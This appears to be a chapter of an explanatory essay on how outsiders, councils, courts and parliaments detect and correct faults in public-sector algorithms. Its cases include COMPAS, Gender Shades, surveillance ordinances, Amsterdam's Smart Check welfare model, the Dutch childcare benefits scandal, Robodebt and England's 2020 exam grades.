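A judge can trust the label equally in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get it in group A as in the other group. The tool catches 70% of reoffenders in each group, so the whole difference comes from the base rates, the shares of each group that reoffend.

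In general, if p is the base rate, v the predictive value and s the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

This gives 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30 for group A and 0.25 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.075 for group B. If v and s are equal across groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no false accusations.

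Adjusting the threshold for one group cannot fix this. To raise group B's false positive rate to 30%, the tool would have to mislabel 24 of the group's 80 non-reoffenders. Even if it caught all 20 reoffenders, only 20 of its 44 labels would be correct, a predictive value of about 45%. Raising the threshold for group A instead could lower that group's false positive rate, but the tool would miss more of its reoffenders.

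More testing could not have settled the dispute, because it was partly about whose risk of error matters more. The same argument could arise over the welfare model, which flags honest single parents at twice the rate of other honest claimants. The agency might truthfully reply that 30% of its flags are correct in both groups, which would be possible if fraud were about twice as common among single parents' claims. As with the choice of threshold, a statistician could not tell the agency whether the extra delays for honest single parents are acceptable.

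The base rates also need checking. COMPAS predicts arrests, and if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues make the same point about Rotterdam, where some of the training data came from anonymous tips and from campaigns that investigated particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one area. A model can be equally accurate for two groups when its accuracy is measured against records that are unfair to one of them.

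The disparity ProPublica found was still real, and Northpointe's defence did not prove that the tool was fair. But journalists who publish only one measure of fairness invite the reply that another looks fine. They would do better to report both, with the base rates, and explain which measure they think should count and why.

### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

Outsiders can test a product more easily when nobody disputes the right answers and anyone can use it. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Developers could send photographs to the companies' online services and get labels back, so the researchers did not need the code or special permission.

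Buolamwini and Gebru needed better photographs than two established test sets provided. About 80% of the faces in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker skin and still score well overall. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified the skin types on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers divided the faces into four groups by skin type and gender.

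Overall, the programs labelled between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly. The errors were far from evenly spread, as the 2017 results show:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have hidden how high the error rates were for darker-skinned women. The researchers also considered whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. South Africa's portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and included people with a wide range of skin types. In this set, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else.

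The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. In August 2018, a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
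| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their overall errors fell too, so improving results for darker-skinned women did not make them worse for other people. Amazon's error in 2018 was close to IBM's and Face++'s before anyone named them.

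The comparison suggests that publicity worked but can't prove it. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from an even worse start. The three named companies might have improved without the study, though it would be a coincidence for all of them to make their largest gains on the group it had highlighted.

A company can also improve its result on a test without improving its product as much. The researchers had not shared their photographs with the companies between the two tests, but had published enough detail for others to assemble a similar set. IBM assembled one and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the researchers' follow-up test. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the labels in which its program was more than 99% confident. Face analysis is also used to check whether two photographs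 show the same person. When NIST compared demographic groups on this task in 2019, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the program.

### What pooled complaints can show

An outsader could not test the welfare agency's model in this way, because only the agency can send it claims. But the people it affects can report what happened to them, and somebody can combine the reports. Regulators in other fields have long done this. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from medicines and looks more closely at products with many reports. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their later inspection results, and propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms.

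Workers can also help find faults. American aviation has a reporting system where pilots and others describe safety problems. The hotline staff in Allegheny County often recognised that an individual family's score was wrong, but apparently never discovered the technical fault that caused the error. If they had recorded each doubtful score in a shared log, an analyst might have noticed how many of the calculations contained zeros.

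Several organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These draw heavily on news coverage, so they tend to contain cases that journalists found interesting. They are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but much less useful for estimating how often. Researchers can also collect users' reports directly, as in the study of 290 cases in which AI agents caused problems with people's files. Those users knew they were using an agent and could see that files were missing, whereas a claimant whose rent money is late sees only the delay.

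Complaint rates also differ between groups. In American cities, residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad streets, according to research that Raji and colleagues cite, but early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator seemed, if anything, to come more often from minority neighbourhoods. Because the direction of the difference varies, nobody can apply a standard correction.

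Uneven reporting can make a model seem to favor the group it treats worse. The welfare model wrongly flags about 120 single parents and 230 other people each month. Suppose that 1% of these single parents complain, perhaps because they have less time or more to fear from the agency, and 3% of the others do. Over a year, the agency would receive about 14 complaints from single parents and 83 from the others, or 6 for every 10,000 honest claims by single parents and 9 for every 10,000 by others. An official who relied on the complaints would conclude that the model treats single parents better, although it wrongly flags them at twice the rate.

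An ombudsman could use the complaints as a reason to open the agency's files and count the flags properly. Raji and colleagues propose roughly this, with inspectors using complaints to decide where to go first. They also want the system to seek out reports from groups that seldom complain.

### Refused records and legal threats

Most investigations of this kind fail at the start because the organisation will not hand over what the investigators need. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) treats Rotterdam's disclosures as an exception among municipalities, and they were so useful partly by accident. Agencies can cite privacy or a supplier's trade secrets, and these objections are sometimes valid, since training data about welfare recipients can reveal their debts and mental health. But an agency could let an approved researcher run tests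 on the agency's computers without releasing any records.

Money is another obstacle. Lighthouse Reports had to spend scarce funds on requests and appeals, including in Ireland, where authorities increasingly charge requesters for the cost of answering. A newsroom that spends two years investigating one city must leave many others unexamined.

People who test a company's product without its consent may break its terms of service and face a lawsuit. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society organisations that had been monitoring it. Raji and colleagues, who collected these cases, contrast them with nursing home inspections and financial audits, where inspectors and auditors have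 a right to see the records.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that even official auditors typically have only limited access to the systems they audit. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs, as in Gender Shades, would probably have missed Rotterdam's unexplained language code.

Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* examines a crude welfare algorithm, consisting of a spreadsheet and a script, that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades to decide whom to check for fraud. The reporters obtained the tool, reconstructed its calculations and concluded that its scores were both random and prejudiced. People with high scores could face unannounced home visits.

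The newsroom had investigated fraud models in five European countries by the time it published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* in 2025. France's family benefits agency confirmed to the reporters that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, worked hard to remove bias before relying on its model. New biases appeared when the city tried the model on real applications, and the city abandoned the project. A model that appears unbiased before launch therefore still needs testing afterward.

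Outside scrutiny of deployed systems could become routine with steady funding. *Algorithms under scrutiny*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, argues for "AI observatories", standing bodies that track where organisations use AI and whom it harms. They could look for problems routinely as well as respond to reported ones. HIIG acknowledges that governments or companies that fund an observatory may press it to soften its criticism, and that an observatory can only publish its findings and hope that a regulator acts. HIIG therefore asks lawmakers to require access to data.

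The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study the risks these pose to society. The detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025. Raji and colleagues had criticised the proposal for limiting access to academics, which leaves out most of the journalists who do this kind of work. The right doesn't extend to a city's welfare department, so a researcher who wants to examine a fraud model there still has to file a records request and may wait two years for an answer.

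## Public review before a system is adopted

Rotterdam used a model to score its welfare recipients for about four years, and had already stopped by the time reporters measured the model's biases. A review before adoption could catch some faults before they delay anyone's payment. A system is also easiest to drop at that stage, because the agency hasn't yet trained staff to use it or built the expected savings into its budget.

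Green, who found that people overseeing an algorithm can't reliably catch its errors, proposes a two-stage public review. First, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing. Then the public, or a body that answers to the public, must review and approve that justification before the agency may use the algorithm.

### Green's two stages

The agency's report must answer two questions, the first of which is whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green starts with "red lines", uses that no gain in accuracy could make acceptable. His examples are police facial recognition and predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime. For other uses, the agency assesses the decision and the algorithm separately.

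A decision needs discretion when officials must weigh conflicting aims in circumstances nobody could have classified beforehand. An algorithm is trustworthy, in Green's sense, if tests on the actual task show that it predicts accurately and fairly, and if outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The agency must also be able to measure the outcome it wants to predict. The standard is higher when a wrong prediction would do more harm. Staff trust in the algorithm is irrelevant, since people often distrust good algorithms and trust bad ones.

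| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, mostly or entirely; the algorithm helps only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, mostly or entirely; the algorithm helps only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

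Green describes the cells as the ends of two scales, so many systems will fall between them, as does the welfare agency's work. Comparing the address on a form with the one on a tenancy agreement needs almost no discretion, while deciding whether an unexplained 400 euros is undeclared income or a loan from the claimant's sister needs a good deal. A fraud model that is wrong about 350 of the 500 people it flags would probably not qualify for the lower row.

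The second question is whether people can work with the algorithm as planned. Developers would first watch laypeople use it in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the test with practitioners. The agency could adopt it only if these tests suggested that staff decide better with the algorithm than without it and can do the checking expected of them. The European Commission's experiment with 1,411 professionals resembled such a test. Both of its AI systems would have failed, because the professionals chose no better with advice than without. Green would also require a plan for monitoring after adoption, such as a record of overrides that analysts can check for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required a test of case review before adoption.

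For the second stage, Green borrows existing procedures. A city department could follow the surveillance law that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018, under which departments publish a report, discuss it at an open council meeting, and wait for the council's vote. A state or federal agency could use "notice and comment", the American procedure for making regulations. The agency announces a proposal, takes comments from anyone, and explains how the final rule responds to them.

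These procedures give the public different amounts of power. A council can reject a department's proposal. Under notice and comment, the agency makes the final decision itself, although a court may later find that it ignored the comments. Only the council vote fully meets Green's requirement that someone other than the agency adopting the system approve it.

### Surveillance ordinances in American cities

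In 2016, campaigners in the United States began pressing for local laws that make police disclose surveillance tools and get approval for them. Until then, departments had mostly treated buying these tools as an internal matter, and suppliers often made them sign nondisclosure agreements. More than 20 places have since passed such a law, according to Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*.

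San Francisco passed its ordinance in 2019. The city's auditors describe the original procedure in the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025):

1. A department writes an impact report on what the technology would collect and how it could affect residents.
2. A city technology committee turns this into a draft use policy, and recommends that the Board of Supervisors (the city's legislature) adopt, change or reject it.
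3. The report and the draft go online at least 30 days before the Board meets.
4. The Board adopts the policy if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy protects civil liberties.
5. The department publishes the final policy and then reports on how it uses the technology, at first every year and now every two years.

By August 2024 the city had 53 approved policies. Another 31 technologies that it had already been using in 2019 still had none, and 22 of these belonged to the police. The ordinance gave departments until the end of 2019 to submit policies for existing equipment, but let them keep using it until the Board decided. A department could therefore avoid a refusal by not submitting a policy.

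The auditors don't say how many proposals the Board refused. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws* (Fidler, 2020) doesn't either, but it compares whether cities used their new powers at all. Seven of the fourteen were actively overseeing surveillance and four were not. Two laws were too new to judge, and Fidler could not establish what had happened in Nashville. Every law except New York City's let the council or a separate body reject a purchase. New York's council could only demand reports, and the police had barely complied, according to a 2021 study summarised by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that worked on it.

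Southerland, who studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, found little evidence that these laws had been central to stopping surveillance tools, apart from outright bans on particular ones. But some of the laws' influence wouldn't appear in a count of refusals. In Oakland, a business group offered $75,000 for cameras in Chinatown that would share footage with the police. The proposal was dropped before any vote, after the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of volunteers, signalled that it couldn't recommend the plan. The money went to street lighting instead. The same commission discovered a crime-forecasting function in a data analysis tool it was reviewing, and the council then banned predictive policing. Police may also decide not to propose a tool they expect to be rejected, and meeting minutes wouldn't record that decision.

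Compliance has been the weaker part. Oakland's commission recommended a two-year halt to automated licence plate readers, cameras that log passing cars, largely because the police had not carried out the audits or delivered the annual reports the law required. The commission's chair eventually sued the city. In Seattle, an advisory group asked that the police keep plate data for 45 days instead of 90, but the council kept the 90-day period. Councils in all four cities can ignore such advice without giving a reason.

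The reports that departments do file can be nearly empty. San Francisco's fire department reported only that staff had used its drones "according to policy". San Jose's report on a gunshot detector, by contrast, shows that 64% of alerts in 2023 were real gunshots and 19% were false alarms. A council can use those figures when deciding whether to renew the contract.

Whether such a law would cover the welfare agency's fraud model depends on how it defines surveillance. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing* explains the difficulty of writing a definition broad enough for future tools and narrow enough to apply. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) observed that most American technology laws did not address automated decision systems. San Diego narrowed its rules in 2024 by exempting databases and security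 cameras from review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). Pflugerville, Texas, instead tightened oversight of both AI and surveillance tools after cancelling a contract for surveillance cameras, Leh reports in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (2026).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam put a welfare model through a process close to Green's two stages, though in a different order. The city spent three years developing Smart Check to help staff decide which benefit applications to investigate. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 pieces of data and learned from past applications.

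At the end of 2021 the developers presented the model, its data and their bias tests to the city's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and interest group representatives that advised on welfare. The members asked questions, deliberated by themselves and, according to the city's research website openresearch.amsterdam, advised the city in March 2022 to stop. They considered it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find irregularities in a small percentage of applications. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control.

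The city continued with the project. The developers removed variables that might lead to discrimination, took more care over personal data and prepared a pilot. According to the register entry before the pilot began, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at picking out applications worth investigating.

The pilot ran on real applications from April to August 2023. In the city's evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Early that November, Hans de Zwart, a researcher the team had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He argued that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The same month, the responsible alderman decided to stop development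 because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed to the decision on 17 April 2024, after a committee presentation and a technical session for councillors.

People who have studied the project disagree about what happened. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on how it scored applicants. Their investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the pilot showed the system was "still not fair and effective", a harsher verdict than the city's. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on the technology blog The Digital Speaker, describes early versions as unfair to migrants and men, and a later one as unfair to Dutch nationals and women, which would mean the developers' correction shifted the bias instead of removing it.

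The city says citizen participation played a "crucial role". This description is generous to the city, which continued for another year and a half after the Participation Council asked it not to go ahead. The council's objections resembled the ones that eventually prevailed, but the alderman acted after a pilot and an expert's recommendation, so it is impossible to know whether the council's 2022 advice would have stopped anything by itself. The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024.

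Amsterdam's experience is still a good argument for letting elected politicians decide. A technical team whose model beat the old method on most measures might well have continued. The alderman stopped because a question about discrimination was unresolved, which is a judgement about who should bear the risk.

### How large a pilot would have to be

A pilot can easily fail to show whether a system is biased. Suppose, as before, that the welfare agency's fraud model would wrongly flag 6% of honest single parents and 3% of other honest claimants. To test the model before adopting it, the agency fully investigates every claim in a random sample.

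A sample of 1,000 claims would include about 200 honest single parents and 770 other honest people, and the model would probably flag about 12 of the first group and 23 of the second. Although the first rate is double the second, a test using the usual statistical standard would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. That chance rises to roughly 77% with 2,000 claims and about 98% with 5,000.

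The agency normally investigates 500 claims a month, so even the middle option is four months' work, nearly all of it spent on people who have done nothing wrong. An agency that can't do that much work should tell the public in advance that its pilot may miss a large disparity. Otherwise officials may present an inconclusive result as evidence that there is no large disparity.

### Citizens' juries and assemblies

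Anyone can speak at a council hearing, but those who come tend to have strong opinions and the time to attend. Organisers of a citizens' jury try to avoid this by choosing members by lot. They usually invite a large random group, then select from those who accept so that the jury resembles the population in age, sex, education and similar respects. Members are normally paid for their time. Over several days they question witnesses who disagree with one another, discuss the matter with the help of a neutral chair, and vote on recommendations. A citizens' assembly works the same way but with more people, often around a hundred.

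Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and health researchers in Manchester convened two such juries on AI in 2019. Each had 18 members and sat for five days. The jurors compared hypothetical AI systems, where the more accurate systems provided less explanation of their decisions. They considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme. They preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, but valued an explanation at least as highly as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice.

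The regulator drew on these results in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which treats context as important to how much explanation people need. So the jurors had some effect on policy, but they had no say over any system an agency was about to buy, and no agency had to answer them. Governments have sometimes given assemblies on other subjects a much stronger role. Ireland's parliament called a referendum on abortion after an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution.

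*The urban right to AI* proposes permanent panels for cities, called "deliberation cells", which would meet repeatedly and have links to both the department that checks compliance and the elected body that authorises a system. Unlike members of a jury that disbands after five days, panel members could learn from one case to the next and revisit a system once it is running.

A jury drawn from the whole population would also include few of the people a welfare model affects. If claimants make up a fifth of the population, a jury of 18 would have three or four. Amsterdam instead consulted a body that specialised in welfare, and got a much more pointed answer than a general discussion of accuracy and explanation would have produced. A welfare agency could reserve half the seats for claimants, but it would then have to justify not using a representative sample.

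### Consultation used as cover

An agency can hold every scheduled meeting, change nothing, and then point to the meetings when someone objects. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) traces this problem to the records agencies keep. Officials can easily record attendance, comments about data security and requests for a better design, but they have no category for "do not build this". Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and look for it in 22 documents about systems in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland.

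Allegheny County's account of its child welfare tool describes community engagement as a priority and mentions six project-specific meetings. A separate evaluation names the participants as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions participation by families whose records went into the tool.

Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Opponents later told the city council that the city was using a racially biased technology on its Black residents. A councilman who supported the contract answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council renewed it. Pandey and Saxena read his answer as turning an objection to the whole practice into one preference to weigh against another.

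Oakland did better because its law requires consultation before the decision rather than after it. The council may approve a surveillance technology only after it has considered the privacy commission's recommendation and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. In Allegheny, consultation was something for the county to report, not a legal condition of the decision. However, Oakland's nine volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff and depended on the police for documents that the police did not always provide.

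Pandey and Saxena chose their three cases to illustrate the argument and studied mainly what officials wrote down. An objection missing from the record may still have influenced somebody in private. Pandey and Saxena also interpret Oakland's success as moving the trap elsewhere, which makes their theory hard to disprove. But Amsterdam, which they did not study, fits the theory rather well, because the Participation Council said "stop" and the developers responded by removing variables.

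Some campaigners conclude that formal review does harm. They argue that a surveillance ordinance gives police a list of steps to complete, after which they can answer any critic by saying that the public process approved the tool. Green makes the same criticism of case review, so it could also be made against his own remedy. Southerland takes the argument seriously but still thinks the laws are worth having, because campaigners can use the information and the hearings to fight for bans, as they did in Seattle after a detective used a facial recognition service without permission.

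A few rules would make the abuse harder. The council could require the agency to record advice to stop as such and to answer it in writing before any vote. It could also give the advisory body its own staff. These rules wouldn't guarantee that officials listen, but an agency that overruled its advisers would have to do so openly.

### Delay and the timing of the vote

San Francisco's Board adopted its first use policy two years after the ordinance passed. The city had assigned one full-time employee to administer the ordinance, and it used the same procedure for a device that anonymously counts park visitors and a drone capable of facial recognition. The city's auditors recommended copying San Jose, where a privacy office sorts proposed uses by risk. Low-risk uses need no plan, medium-risk uses are posted online for public comment, and only the riskiest go to the city council. San Francisco's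 Board rejected the recommendation, arguing that treating every technology as risky keeps the process consistent.

San Jose's approach seems better, because councillors who spend an evening on park counters have less time to review drones. But whoever assigns the risk level can keep a system from going to a vote. A privacy office is a safer choice for that role than the department that wants the software or the company that sells it.

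A more serious objection is that councillors vote before anyone knows how the system will perform. Smart Check looked fair when tested on past applications, but its fairness in real use was uncertain. Green's laboratory tests would help, but they can't reproduce a busy office or next year's claimants. This could be a reason for the public to wait for results before deciding. San Francisco's voters moved in this direction in 2024, when they let the police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy. The police may then keep using it until the Board decides, however long that takes.

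A council could get the same evidence without giving up the first vote. It could approve a fixed-length pilot, write down the sample size and acceptable error rates beforehand, and vote again when the results came in. The EFF, a digital rights group, wants surveillance laws to require something similar. Councils would reconsider their approvals every year, and use of a technology would end unless the council approved it again.

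San Diego shows that councillors can change their minds. For existing technologies, the city's law requires a community meeting in each affected district, review by a privacy board and a council vote (City of San Diego). In mid-2026 a majority of the council voted to keep licence plate readers from the company Flock. Five months later, on 16 November, the council voted 7–0 to end their use, according to the local campaign group PANA (*San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026; *The Flock fight was not a one-off*, 2026). Several members had changed their positions as concern grew about privacy and police abuse (Hindmon and Rusch, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, 2026). Before the vote, Bowen noted that the mayor can veto such a decision (*City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*, 2026).

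A crowd was in the council chamber for the reversal, but benefit claimants can rarely gather one. An expiry date on the agency's permission to use the fraud model would help them more than a right to petition for another vote. If the permission ran out after twelve months, the agency would have to present its figures for wrongful flags to renew it, whether or not anyone had organised a protest.

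## Courts, legislatures and independent watchdogs

A city council that has to renew permission for an AI system can let that permission lapse. Most systems have no expiry date, so someone has to make the agency change them once they are running. Journalists, researchers and advisory panels can expose faults, but an agency can usually ignore them without breaking any rule.

Several institutions share the powers that can force a change, but none holds them all, so a known fault often passes from one to another before anyone corrects it. Parliamentary inquiries and Australia's royal commissions can demand documents and question officials in public. Audit offices and ombudsmen can see an agency's files but can rarely impose a remedy. A court can stop a system or order repayment, but only after someone sues. Parliaments can change the law and, in many countries, bring down a minister or a whole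 government.

### Three failures and their dates

In three well-documented cases, the fault was corrected between four days and about three years after it became public. The Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. The Australian government billed welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe, under a scheme known as Robodebt. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, gave pupils calculated grades after the pandemic closed schools.

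| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | English exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | From 2009 | 2015 | 13 August 2020 |
| First warning | Late 2012, from officials to their minister | 2014, inside the government | 10 August 2020 or earlier |
| Public exposure | August 2017 | By the end of 2016 | 13 August 2020 |
| Halt | October to December 2019 | November 2019 | 17 August 2020 |
| People affected | 25,000 to 35,000 labelled malicious or grossly negligent | 381,000 who paid money they did not owe | A-level pupils, for whom the algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' grades |
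| Money | €192 million in old claims still open against labelled people | More than A$750 million wrongly collected | None |

These cases are better evidence of how governments correct a systematic error than of the dangers of machine learning. The Dutch authority had a model that learned from past applications, but much of the harm came from harsh rules that officials wrote and applied themselves. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the English grades depended on fixed statistical rules.

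### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, the Dutch childcare allowance has covered part of parents' costs. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, blamed much of the damage on an "all or nothing" rule. If parents had paid only part of their own contribution, or a signature was missing, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even though the childcare provider already had the money. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances and so faced the largest repayment demands.

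The law did not require this. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised that the authority could reclaim less and assess each case on its merits. The authority chose the strict reading, which he had also called "arguable".

A risk model helped decide which applications received extra checks. It used several dozen indicators, including one based on nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the processing discriminatory. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the tax authority had selected parents of foreign descent up to twice as often on average, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the algorithm at the centre of the scandal, whereas the inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles. The two accounts are compatible because the model affected who was checked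 and the rule determined how much a failed check cost them. The tax authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, without needing a model, because investigators suspected their childcare provider.

Officials reviewed the selected applications by hand. But those on the fraud team thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith, and one missing document was enough to trigger full repayment. The law had no hardship clause for a more sympathetic reviewer to use. Objections took far too long, and the staff who handled them were not independent of the official who made the first decision.

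The authority also labelled some parents as malicious or grossly negligent, which took away their right to an affordable repayment plan and could lead to the forced sale of their home. A later random check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases where the authority had failed to record its reasons or tell the parents what they were, so it does not mean that 94% were provably innocent.

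In late 2012, officials advised the responsible state secretary, a junior minister, not to reclaim every year's payments from one group of parents. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, then upheld full recovery, and the officials told him he had no legal alternative. The tax authority had sought such rulings to set a precedent. For the next seven years, most parents who went to court found that the judges had already approved full recovery.

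The National Ombudsman exposed part of the problem in August 2017, in a report on the authority's treatment of 232 families. He recommended apologies and compensation. The next month, the state secretary told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, and later called that answer "idiotic". Ministers treated the affair as isolated, and the authority left parents to claim damages for themselves.

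An official inside the authority had already argued for compensation in a memo that March. Parliament received the complete memo only after someone read its legal advice aloud at a hearing in 2020. Neither the ombudsman's report nor ordinary parliamentary questions had led to its release.

In June 2019, questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws led officials to re-examine the original fraud case and find it too weak. On 9 October, two state secretaries decided to replace the rule with proportionate repayments. The Council of State reversed its case law two weeks later. In early November, members of parliament got the government to suspend forced collection in the related cases. Journalists and members of parliament did more than the courts to end the practice, although the ombudsman had given them a documented case to pursue.

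The cabinet resigned in January 2021, a few weeks after the inquiry reported (DutchNews.nl, 2023). Parliament then commissioned a second, wider inquiry into how the injustice could have happened, which led to the report *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024).

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings for the year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by "income averaging", which spreads the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

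Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule), the system calculates that she received A$400 too much in each of those 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

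Averaging works for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits often lack. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. A caseworker who asked for the student's payslips would have spotted the mistake. But the government largely skipped that step and left recipients to disprove debts that could date back to 2010.

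The Robodebt scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government continued it for almost three more years. Several watchdogs investigated it. Recipients also appealed to a tribunal, whose members rejected income averaging in many cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could cancel that debt and keep issuing others based on the same arithmetic. Even reviewers who understood the fault and had the power to overturn the result could not stop it from recurring.

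A Federal Court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, ended the practice. According to BTW Media, the government accepted that averaged tax data alone could not establish her debt and consented to the court's orders. This account is more exact than news reports, which often describe the case as a ruling that the scheme was unlawful. Soon afterwards the government stopped raising debts against anyone on that basis. No judge had tried the whole scheme, but a Federal Court case was much harder to contain than a tribunal appeal.

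The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A later government put the number of victims above 500,000 in its statement on the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, presumably because it included the many people who were billed but never paid.

That government had promised a royal commission during its election campaign, and set one up in August 2022. The commission obtained over 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses, and its livestream drew 686,161 viewers, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Witnesses described officials who ignored advice about the scheme's legality. The scheme had been halted nearly three years before the commission was set up, so the inquiry could explain the failure but could not have ended it sooner.

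### England's exam grades in August 2020

England's 2020 exam grading reversed the usual order of case review. Teachers, who knew the pupils, judged each of them first, and an algorithm then overrode many of their judgements. Afterwards, nobody could do much for an individual pupil. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), published by the higher education think tank HEPI three days before the results, criticised the rules because a pupil could not appeal on the ground that a grade was unfair. If Ofqual had followed its own procedure correctly, the grade would generally stand.

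Results came out on 13 August. The next day, in The Education Hub's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020), the education department disputed the claim that 40% of pupils had their grades lowered, arguing that teachers' grades had only ever been one part of the calculation. On 15 August Ofqual published rules that would have let pupils use mock exam results in an appeal, and then withdrew them. Members of the Education Committee reminded Ofqual's leaders of this at a UK Parliament hearing. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades and used the teachers' grades instead.

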